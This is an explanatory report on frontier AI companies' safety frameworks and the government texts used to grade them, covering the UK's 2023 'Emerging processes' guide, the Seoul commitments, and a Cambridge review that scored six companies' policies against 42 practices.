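# Government Guidance as a Standard for Grading Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

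## Company safety frameworks and the government texts used to judge them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model carrying out AI research by itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

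Governments took up the subject at almost the same time, and since October 2023 several have issued texts that list what a safety framework should contain. Researchers and campaign groups now judge company documents by those lists, although some of the officials who wrote the texts had said plainly that they were not setting a standard.

### Thresholds and mitigations

For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, required stronger safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy a CBRN weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes those safeguards as enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. It calls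 a promise of this form an if-then commitment.

The "if" half is a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the company must act. The "then" half is a set of mitigations, or measures that lower risk. Some mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Others stop users from misusing the model, for instance by blocking harmful requests.

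Before any mitigations apply, the company has to describe how a model could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, because that account determines which abilities to look for. It then tests the model, usually before release and often during training as well, and tries to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would miss the model crossing the threshold. Once the model has crossed it, the mitigations take effect, or the company halts deployment or development if they are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds a governance part, in which the company explains how it will make sure it follows its own policy.

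In 2025, it proved hard to tell whether the "if" half had been met. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out, from their own pre-release tests, that people might misuse their new models to help create biological weapons. All three applied stronger protections as a precaution. In practice, a threshold that looks clear can therefore depend on a company's judgement about what it cannot rule out.

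### Why outsiders grade the documents

An AI company that sets a risk threshold also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, so each developer sets its own. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating these decisions before release and no standardised external audits. They also note that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits, which AI companies' frameworks typically lack.

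Grading from outside is a partial substitute. Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI give several reasons for it. A grader may find weaknesses that the company can then fix, as peer reviewers do for a scientific paper. Public grades may push companies to compete for the best one. Regulators may one day have to judge frameworks by law, and they will need practice. The public mostly lacks the expertise to read these documents critically, so it has little other protection against "safety washing", where a company claims its framework is better than it is.

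Companies are more likely to compete for good grades when people regard the grading as legitimate, which partly explains the appeal of government texts. A low-scoring company is likely to dispute criteria that a research group invented itself. It would find criteria from an official text harder to dismiss, especially if it had signed the text.

### Four degrees of legal force

The official texts differ a good deal in what happens to a company that ignores them.

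Of the government texts used to judge company frameworks, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) has the least legal force. Officials issued it in autumn 2023 as a companion document when the UK was encouraging frontier companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. In the introduction, they called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". But they also offered it as a guide to "what good policy might look like" and hoped it would help others compare companies' policies, so anyone who grades with it can cite those lines in support.

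A voluntary pledge goes a step further, because the company makes a promise. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). METR counts four more that have joined since. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the promises as "voluntary commitments". A signatory that leaves out a promised element has broken its promise, whereas a company that skips an item in the UK menu has only declined a suggestion, though no regulator can fine either one for it.

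The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on those whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. Companies may sign the code presented on the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and follow it as evidence that they meet those duties. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that the code itself "does not impose obligations". It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the Act's duties with fines.

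A company may legally stay outside the code, but it must then find another way to satisfy the Commission. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' unofficial copy, *Article 55.2*, a provider gets a legal presumption of conformity by meeting a European harmonised standard, which is a separate and more formal kind of document. A company that adheres to the code can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance but gets no such presumption (DLA Piper, 2025).

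Only statutes bind companies outright. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties to implement, publish and adhere to a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). State legislators amended the act to align it with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

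Lawyers call official guidance and pledges "soft law" when they carry no legal penalty of their own. The British menu and the Seoul pledge are clear examples. The EU code also qualifies, although it is based on an Act that does carry penalties.

Whether a text is legally binding is a poor guide to how demanding it is. A committee of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The law requires developers to have thresholds but lets them define those thresholds. British officials had no power to compel companies, but they described what a good threshold would look like in far more detail. A grader who wants a demanding list of criteria may therefore do better with the British text.

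In order of date, the main texts are:

- 27 October 2023: the UK government's guidance on emerging safety processes, a menu.
- 21 May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, a voluntary pledge.
- 10 July 2025: the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a code that helps to show compliance.
- 29 September 2025: California's SB 53, a statute in force since 1 January 2026.
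- 27 March 2026: the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has a state law on frontier AI as well.

### From official text to score

Graders usually judge a company's framework against one of these texts with a gap analysis, an item-by-item comparison that shows what the framework lacks. They split the official text into items, look in the company's document for a passage that addresses each one, and mark the item as met, partly met or missing. Researchers were doing this within months of the first texts. By the time Alaga and colleagues wrote their paper, Anderson-Samways and colleagues had already compared Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had checked company statements against 42 practices from that guidance.

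The grader makes choices at each step that affect the score, including how to split the government text into separate items. For example, one paragraph of the Seoul commitments concerns thresholds and includes at least five requests: set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether a model has breached them, take input from trusted actors, explain how the company arrived at them, and give examples. A company that publishes thresholds and checks its models against them, but does nothing else on the list, probably passes if the grader treats the paragraph as a single item and scores two out of five if the grader separates the requests.

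Matching passages to items is no easier, because companies use different terms. NVIDIA, for example, rates its models' risk from MR1 to MR5. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report lists these scores as NVIDIA's risk thresholds, while METR leaves NVIDIA out of the nine companies that have capability thresholds. Both descriptions can be right, since NVIDIA's rating depends on a model's intended use and level of autonomy as well as its capabilities. But a grader whose item is just "thresholds" has to decide whether NVIDIA's ratings count.

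Presence scoring gives credit when a document mentions an element, without judging whether the measure would work. The table in METR's comparison, for example, covers nine elements, from thresholds and security for model weights to rules for updating the policy, and names the companies whose policies include each one. According to the table, Cohere's policy includes four of the nine, and Naver's and NVIDIA's include five each. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine, so the table shows no difference between them. METR presented it as insight into current practice, not as a ranking, and warned that some of the policies differ substantially.

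The biological weapons thresholds of two of those six, OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates technology company G42, show how much they can differ. G42 sets a threshold at the point where a model "could facilitate biological security threats", and elsewhere narrows this to enabling a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. OpenAI's threshold also concerns novices, but it requires that the model give them meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

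That addition gives testers a baseline. They can give one group of novices the model and another group the 2021 tools, then measure how much further the first group gets. G42's two passages don't specify a baseline, so its testers would have to choose one, and the result could depend heavily on that choice. Presence scoring gives both companies the same mark.

Judging adequacy means asking whether the threshold would be triggered in time and whether the safeguards behind it would hold. Alaga and colleagues built their rubric around such questions. Under their credibility criterion, graders rate from A to F how likely a framework is to keep risk at an acceptable level if the company follows it. Graders look for a clear causal account that leads from the threats through the thresholds and tests to the safeguards. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 would help its grade but would not be enough by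 itself, because a company can measure a danger precisely and still respond to it badly.

The developers of this kind of grading acknowledge that many of its criteria are difficult to measure objectively, that different graders may reach different scores, and that few people have the knowledge to make the judgements credibly. Presence scoring is cruder, but a second reader can check it against the document in an afternoon. This makes a government text with numbered items and yes-or-no marks attractive to researchers who want reproducible results.

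Government texts written to inform or bind companies may not be a fair measure of how good their frameworks are. The UK government warned that some practices in its own guidance might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable, and said that companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. A framework that omits some of these practices may therefore reflect a sensible decision. Statutes have the opposite problem, because a company can do everything the law requires of large developers and still have thresholds that trigger too late. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might be one under which a company trains no frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. This is stricter than any currently recommended practice, so a company could follow every recommendation and still fall well short of that ideal.

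## The UK's "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", October 2023

"Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" came out of preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government opened formal talks with other countries and several frontier companies on 4 September, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One of its five objectives for the summit was to identify "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" to make frontier AI safer. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas.

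Seven companies published their safety policies at the government's request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government released its guide the same day, 27 October. Its press release for both, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named only six companies because Inflection was added late.

The dates suggest that the companies did not publish their policies in response to the guide, although a minister told the UK Parliament after the summit that they had. The answers in Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) follow the nine headings, but the company had already sent them to the government in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the guide came out. The government shared the guide with the companies before publication but did not say how long before. A company that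 left out one of the detailed practices may not have known that anyone would look for it.

### Nine areas and 42 practices

Officials divided the nine areas into 42 categories of practice. They noted that many leading companies had already committed to six of the areas in July 2023. They meant the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The same seven companies had accepted these on 21 July, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

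| Area | Categories of practice | Among the July 2023 commitments | Example of what a company would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | No | Set risk thresholds before reaching them |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Yes | Test for dangerous capabilities during and after training |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Yes | Tell the government about a model before training it |
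| Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Yes | Screen staff who have access to sensitive assets |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Yes | Accept reports from outsiders who get round a model's safeguards |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Yes | Research watermarks for AI-generated text and images |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Yes | Study effects on employment with outside researchers |
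| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | No | Filter harmful requests and harmful outputs |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | No | Search training data for information about making weapons |

The six areas from July contain 25 of the 42 categories, so if a grader gives one point per category, about 60% of the marks come from subjects on which the companies had already made promises. Security alone is worth more points than responsible capability scaling. Officials said they had not listed the areas in order of importance, so these weights reflect only how they divided the text.

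The nine areas also cover much more than a safety framework, which deals mainly with capability scaling and the testing, security and misuse controls that support it. Watermarks, research on employment and the composition of training data usually belong in other company documents. The companies answered the government under all nine headings, so a grader can reasonably mark those answers against the whole guide. Marking a framework alone against the whole guide would penalise the company for omitting subjects it may cover elsewhere.

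### Responsible capability scaling, practice by practice

Responsible capability scaling, the area closest to a safety framework, has seven practices. The first is risk assessment, which officials wanted companies to carry out before training a model as well as before releasing it, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous unreleased model. The assessment should try to cover all plausible and consequential risks, including unlikely ones that would cause severe harm. It should draw on test results, evidence from earlier models, expert advice and audits of the training data, and it should consider the model's potential benefits. The company could repeat the assessment if a later change, such as giving the model access to new tools, might make it more dangerous.

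The next practice is to set thresholds. A company would start with an outcome it wants to avoid, then work out which dangerous capabilities could bring it about. It would measure the risk with its existing mitigations in place, so stronger mitigations could bring the same model below the threshold.

Officials then asked companies to express each threshold as specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. They gave the example of a company that wants to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". That aim is reasonable but not yet testable, because two people could disagree about whether the same results show a significant increase. A testable version might set the threshold at completing 10 of 20 simulated break-ins without human help (these numbers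 are invented). The company would also have to fix the number of attempts and the tools available to the model, since both affect the score. An outsider with the test records could then check the company's conclusion.

The guide also covers "overshooting", where a model passes a threshold before the company has its mitigations ready. Officials suggested setting thresholds conservatively and adding lower buffer thresholds that trigger action earlier. In the invented example, the company might set a buffer at 6 break-ins and start preparing its safeguards when a model reaches it. This only works if the buffer is wide enough for the pace of progress. If the model completes 5 break-ins at one test and 12 at the next, it passes both the buffer and the threshold without warning. The company would need a lower buffer or more frequent tests. Elsewhere in the guide, officials suggested testing at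 predetermined checkpoints during training, which would help.

Officials wrote that companies were unlikely to be able to define a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk they had identified, because the science of evaluation was too young. Companies could therefore also consider expert forecasts, unexpected behaviour found in exploratory work, information from other developers, and what a model could do in combination with other models or tools. Using this wider evidence makes a company less likely to miss a danger, but it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because observers who would agree on a test score may well disagree about how much weight a forecast deserves. The companies that strengthened their protections in 2025 because they could not rule out biological misuse had to make this kind of judgement.

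Officials also advised companies to consult governments and other outsiders when setting thresholds, and said companies might publish the thresholds. The officials argued that thresholds often concern the costs and benefits of a company's decisions for the rest of society.

The third practice is an if-then commitment, under which the company continues with certain steps of development or deployment only if specific mitigations are in place. It then assesses the remaining risk, since the mitigations agreed beforehand may prove too weak. "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" suggests that the company could use a criterion for acceptable risk, such as having reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It also asks the company to inform the government when a model meets a threshold, along with the mitigations it proposes, and again before deployment, when it has put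 them in place and reassessed the risk.

The fourth practice is to match mitigations to a model's stage. Officials listed further training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release, such as publishing the weights. Some models are dangerous even to possess, because the company may be unable to prevent theft, so it might need stronger security before its own staff use the model. Other models become a serious risk only when many people can use them. Officials recommended small or reversible deployments first, so that a company could notice harm while it could still withdraw the model.

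The fifth practice is to prepare for a pause. If a model reaches a threshold before the agreed mitigations are ready, the company should be able to stop a training run or reduce access to a deployed model. It might warn customers in advance that this could happen and plan how to limit the disruption. A company could meet this practice with a contingency plan alone, without promising to pause. That promise is part of the third practice, where the company commits not to proceed without its mitigations. A grader who considers only the fifth practice could therefore credit a company that has never said it would stop.

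The sixth practice is to share details of risk assessments and mitigations with government authorities and other AI companies, including which tests the company runs and which teams are responsible. Companies could remove sensitive details and publish a summary.

The last practice combines internal accountability with outside verification. Officials suggested that the board might sign off the scaling policy and that named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. They also wanted companies to separate roles in risk management so that staff check one another. They wrote much less about outside verification. The summary at the start of the chapter gives "independent audits" as an example, but the detailed guidance includes only "verification mechanisms" that would give outsiders more confidence that the company was following its policy as intended. It does not specify who the verifiers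 would be or what access they would have.

### What the disclaimers exclude

Officials did more than call the guide a menu to limit its authority. They wrote that the government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and was only setting out the current options. Companies could choose which practices applied to them and adapt those to their own models' risks. Officials described the guide as a snapshot and "not the final word", and expected that they had not yet considered some valuable measures. The guide was for information only, and they encouraged readers to take legal advice before adopting any of it. In the press release, the government said that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI safety.

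Officials had good reason not to prescribe a combination of practices, because some conflict with each other. Keeping records of user activity for several months helps a company investigate severe misuse but intrudes further on users' privacy. Letting outside evaluators download a model increases the chance that someone steals it. Officials also acknowledged that every technique for identifying AI-generated content could be circumvented, and that a model might still work out dangerous information even if its developer had removed it from the training data.

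However, much of the guide reads like instructions. Officials told companies to "give external evaluators sufficient time" and to "apply content filters to both model inputs and model outputs", although they softened other passages with "consider" or "may". In the government's press release, Adam Leon Smith of the British Computer Society, which had contributed to the guide, praised it for setting "a new bar". A reader could easily conclude that companies should do everything the guide lists.

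A grader can quote these instructions accurately, but a total score has no official meaning because the government never said how many of the practices were enough or which were essential. The disclaimers are also a problem for the government's own approach, because a company that may choose which practices apply to it can leave out the expensive ones. The government came close to acknowledging this in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, where it wrote that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It expected that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but thought that legislating too early could fail to address the risks or hold back innovation.

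### MIRI's criticism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. Nate Soares wrote its response to the nine areas, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, as the summit was beginning, with input from Matthew Gray. He called most of the government's requests "fine asks" but said that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments".

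One category of the guide covers independent, external evaluators, who should be able to test models throughout their life and especially before release. Officials wanted companies to give evaluators enough time, the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) and access to versions without safety mitigations. Testing those versions would show what users could do if they got past the safeguards or if a thief removed them. Officials also wanted companies to limit evaluators' conflicts of interest and, with some restrictions, let them share their results. The guide recommends independent audits of training data and mentions independent audits of scaling policies.

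Soares quotes and answers the one-line descriptions of the nine areas that the government published with the companies' policies. These descriptions don't mention external evaluators, but the full guide does.

However, the guide does not include the panel of independent actuaries that Soares wanted. The panel would estimate the risk that each major AI company creates, separately from the value it offers. The estimates would help to decide whether a company should be allowed to continue at all or, in theory, how large an insurance premium it should pay to the public for putting people in danger. The external evaluators the guide describes find out what a model can do, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor who checks that a company is following its policy could approve a company whose policy is weak. The closest the guide comes to Soares's proposal is a passing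 reference to "internal and external risk assessments" among the information that a company could give the government before training a model.

Soares listed the panel among the tasks for governments, so it would be unfair to expect it in a guide for companies. The UK announced an AI Safety Institute the day before it published the guide, and the institute began testing models within months. But the government said in 2024 that the institute was not a regulator and would not aim to declare any system safe. The institute met part of Soares's demand by examining models from outside the companies, but it did not produce the public estimates of each company's risk that he wanted.

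He also objected to the idea of responsible scaling itself. Under the guide, a company keeps building more capable models until it reaches a threshold without the right mitigations. Soares wanted companies not to scale up by default, unless they could point to conditions, named in advance, that showed they really needed to. If tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a company following the guide may carry on, unless it has set its thresholds conservatively enough to allow for that uncertainty, while one following Soares's rule would stop. How much this matters depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models are. Soares believed that any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk, and officials did not share that view.

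Another of his points holds even for readers who are less worried. He asked what would happen if a leading company concluded that it could not proceed safely while small research groups were not far behind. The guide covers a pause by one company, including how to prepare its customers, and encourages companies to share information about risk, but it includes no plan for what competitors or governments should do next.

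Soares and Gray then ranked the companies' answers. Both placed Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Meta at the bottom, though Soares said he would give every company an F. In an early draft, Soares put Microsoft above DeepMind because he thought DeepMind had concentrated on short-term problems of bias. He changed his ranking after Gray pointed out that DeepMind had listed helping someone assemble a biological weapon as a risk, while Microsoft never mentioned biological, nuclear or catastrophic risks. Gray also doubted that the documents gave a grader much useful information. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he could not say whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful evaluation would also have to consider companies' track records and other statements.

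### The update that did not appear

"Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" states that it will "need updating regularly" because the technology is so new. In its February 2024 paper, the government promised an update by the end of that year, as part of its work to encourage companies to develop their scaling policies. The Conservative government that made the promise lost office in July 2024. The guide's page on the UK government website lists only one publication date, 27 October 2023, and shows no later version.

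Anyone who grades a framework against the guide in 2026 is using a list written when Anthropic had published its scaling policy and OpenAI was still preparing its own. Officials had little experience to draw on when they described how thresholds, buffers and pauses should work, and they never revised the guide to reflect how companies later used them.

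## How researchers scored six companies against the UK guidance

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, finished scoring companies against the UK guide within four days of its publication. They published the results as a "rapid review" through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. MIRI quoted their ranking on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened.

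The 15 graders included all nine authors. Some were researchers at Oxford or Cambridge, and their fields ranged from AI alignment and forecasting to regulation and the security of language models. They graded the policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published at the government's request, but did not grade Inflection's.

### How the marking worked

The group scored the six companies on each of the guide's 42 categories of practice, giving 2 points for "Meets best practice", 1 for "Maybe meets best practice" and 0 for "Fails to meet best practice". At least two people independently assigned and checked each of the 252 scores. The group borrowed this approach from structured expert elicitation, in which specialists judge separately before they discuss, so that the first opinion does not sway the rest.

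A company that met every practice would score 84 points. The researchers converted each total to a percentage and gave an A for 90% or more, a B from 80%, a C from 70%, a D from 60%, an E from 50% and an F below that.

The middle mark, 1, is ambiguous. For example, officials suggested that companies prepare for worst-case misuse with a technical means of withdrawing a model quickly, warnings to users and a clear chain of approval. A company that described only the technical means might get a 1 for doing part of this. Another might get a 1 for a vague sentence about responding to misuse, because the scorer could not tell what it did, and both marks would count the same in the total.

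### The six scores

The points in the table below are calculated from the published percentages, each of which matches only one whole-number score out of 84. The last column gives the most points a company could have lost in the areas where the researchers said it mainly lost points.

| Company | Score | Points | Grade | Where it mainly lost points | Most it could lose there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
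| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data input controls and audits | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling | 14 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling | 14 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling | 14 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing | 6 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security controls; preventing and monitoring misuse | 28 |

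The three companies with a C lost points on capability scaling because none had published a finished policy. Only Anthropic had. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "currently preparing" its risk management for future models. OpenAI had announced a team to write what it then called its Risk-Informed Development Policy, but the researchers could not tell whether the policy would include thresholds set in advance, extra mitigations at each threshold, or preparations to pause. Microsoft lost points because it referred to the same unfinished OpenAI policy.

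Microsoft could have argued for a few more points. Its reply asked the government to read its answers together with OpenAI's, but the group scored the two companies separately. Microsoft also described a safety board that the two companies had run jointly since 2021, which had reviewed GPT-4. The board used capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release. A threshold that triggers a review does not limit how much risk a company will accept, so the scorers had grounds for withholding full marks. But the authors' comment that Microsoft "simply refers to" OpenAI's policy leaves out the board.

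Anthropic seems to have lost points because, according to the authors, it misread "data input controls" as controls on users' data and so wrote nothing about how it collects or audits training data. That area is worth 8 points. If Anthropic lost all 8 because of the mistake, a correct reading could have raised its score from 82% to 92%, which is an A.

Amazon lost points on reporting because it did not mention model cards (public summaries of a model's abilities and limits), commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments. Reporting accounts for at most 6 of the 35 points it lost. The researchers also noted that Amazon's reply was short and less detailed than the others, which probably explains more of the loss. They praised its account of physical security at its data centres.

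Meta received an F partly because it supports publishing model weights. The guide's section on misuse focuses on models that customers reach through an API, which lets them use a model without holding a copy. Officials acknowledged there that many of the methods were "unavailable" to companies that release their weights, though such companies could still limit misuse to some extent. The researchers quoted this passage in explaining Meta's score. The low mark is a fair description of how well Meta could control misuse, since a company cannot withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. It is weaker evidence that Meta had neglected the guide, because officials wrote that section mainly for models offered through an API.

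### Practices that no company met, and one that all did

The researchers gave two examples of practices that none of the six companies met. One was letting outsiders scrutinise training data, by inviting them to assess it and by sharing the results of the company's own audits. The other was preparing for worst-case or persistent misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. No company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities either. The researchers called these "clear areas for improvement".

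All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". From this the researchers concluded that the wording might be too broad or vague and that the government should tighten it in later editions. The guide supports their suspicion, since it lists ten research topics under that practice, from interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) to privacy and false information, and a company with a project on any of them could claim to comply.

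When every company failed a practice, the researchers mostly blamed the companies, and when every company passed, they blamed its wording. The first inference is less secure than it looks. Officials had warned that training data is sensitive intellectual property and suggested workarounds, such as giving auditors synthetic datasets, so all six companies may have held back because the practice was costly or immature. A company that serves a model through an API may well be able to withdraw it without having thought to describe the procedure in a letter to a government.

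The scale gave no extra credit for doing something unusually well. The authors described OpenAI's safety research as "excellent", but OpenAI earned the same 2 points as Meta and Amazon on the practice that all six companies met.

### What one point is worth

Each practice is worth 2 of the 84 points, or about 2.4 percentage points, and moving from "maybe" to "meets" adds about 1.2. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 63 points (75%) and OpenAI scored 62 (74%), a difference equal to one "maybe" instead of a "meets". Two points could also change a letter grade. Anthropic would have dropped to 79.8% and a C with 2 fewer points, and Meta would have reached exactly 50% and an E with 2 more.

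Marking errors could easily be this large. If the scorers misjudged one practice in ten by a single point, too high as often as too low, a company's total would typically be wrong by about 2 points, and the order of the three companies in the middle would be meaningless. Marking errors are much less likely to explain the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Amazon, or the 9-point gap between Amazon and Meta.

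Soares and Gray of MIRI ranked the same replies and, like the Cambridge group, placed Amazon second to last and Meta last. But they put OpenAI at the top with Anthropic, while the Cambridge group ranked OpenAI fourth. Gray also thought Google DeepMind's answers were equal to or better than Microsoft's in all nine areas, although the two companies had tied at 75% in the Cambridge scores. He noted that one reason for such differences was that the Cambridge group assessed only whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, while he and Soares assessed whether the policies were good.

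Equal weighting is a more basic problem than marking errors, because it would remain even if every mark were correct. Consider two invented companies that differ on only three practices:

| Practice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to pause development or deployment | 2 | 0 |
| Explore databases that record AI-generated content | 0 | 2 |
| Study social effects with outside researchers | 1 | 2 |
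| The other 39 practices | 60 | 60 |
| Total out of 84 | 63 (75%) | 64 (76%) |

Company B scores higher, although it has made no preparations to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous. It makes up the lost points by doing slightly more research on social effects and by exploring databases for identifying AI-generated text and images. It doesn't have to build the databases, because the practice only involves exploring them.

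If a grader decides that preparing to pause matters three times as much as any other practice, the maximum rises to 88 and Company A, with 67 points (76%), overtakes Company B, which stays on 64 (73%). The grader would have to defend the factor of three and could not cite the government, because officials had not ranked the practices. Equal weights avoid that argument, but they also imply that a pause plan and a content database matter equally, which few people would defend.

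### From a menu to a standard

Officials had called the guide a menu and said that best practice did not yet exist. The review described it as 42 "best practice policies" that companies "should be following", and its scale recorded whether each company met or failed to meet "best practice". After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the policies "standards" instead. He wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that his team had checked whether the companies met them and that none had met them all.

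This change of wording affects what a zero means. A company may have good reasons to leave out a practice if the guide is a list of options, but the same omission is a failure if the guide is a standard. The scale had no mark for "does not apply" or "considered and rejected", so the scorers could not record such a decision even if a company explained it. This matters most for Meta, whose F partly reflects a way of releasing models that officials had treated separately.

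The researchers also argued for regulation, writing that their analysis showed the need for rules to ensure best practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation". The scores give that argument some support, because they suggest that even companies that had agreed to publish their policies did not volunteer everything on the government's list. But the scores cannot show that companies were breaking a norm, because the government had not set one.

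### What the companies' replies could reveal

The UK government had asked companies to outline their policies in nine areas, but the group scored their replies against a more detailed list of 42 practices that appeared later. A gap could mean that a company did not follow a practice, that it followed the practice but did not write about it, or that it misunderstood the request. The scorers could not reliably tell which from the replies alone, and companies that wrote more had more chances to earn points.

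The group also could not check whether companies did what they described, or whether the measures would work. Soares made this objection to the whole exercise of asking companies for policies, arguing that "what matters is their actual behavior on the ground" and its consequences.

The scores also went out of date quickly. By 18 December 2023 OpenAI had released the policy as its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would rate each type of risk from low to critical, both before and after applying mitigations. It would release only models rated medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. These rules relate to all three points that the researchers had found unclear seven weeks earlier. If OpenAI had scored zero on those three practices in October and full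 marks in December, its total would have risen from 62 to 68, or 81%, which is a B and one point behind Anthropic.

According to METR's count, all six companies have since published frameworks. The researchers had called publishing them a particular priority, and scoring the companies again would probably give most of them more points for capability scaling.

The researchers anticipated some of these criticisms. They called their work a rapid review and invited more detailed analyses, as well as criticism of their approach and results. They also put the full spreadsheet online so that readers could change the marks and see how the totals changed. A reader who thinks Microsoft deserved credit for its safety board, for example, can test whether that affects the totals. The researchers said they wanted to encourage transparency and a "race to the top". Grading what companies write makes sense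 for that purpose, since a company can improve its grade by writing down more of what it does. Their caveats do less to answer the objection that the list was never a standard, because a slower, more careful review of the same kind would have had the same problem.

Graders can rely less on a single reply by gathering more evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that had contributed to the UK guide, published a report in July 2026 in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers used public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also surveyed the companies, which let them describe practices they had never published. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, so the reviewers had to rely on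 public evidence for those four.

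## The Seoul commitments of 2024 as a checklist

The Cambridge researchers graded companies against a list that none of them had agreed to follow. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This was almost seven months after the UK guide came out. Whether a gap in a signatory's framework breaks a commitment depends on how specific that commitment is.

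### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The signatories promised to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open with outsiders, including governments. The text archived by AGORA lists eight numbered commitments under these three outcomes.

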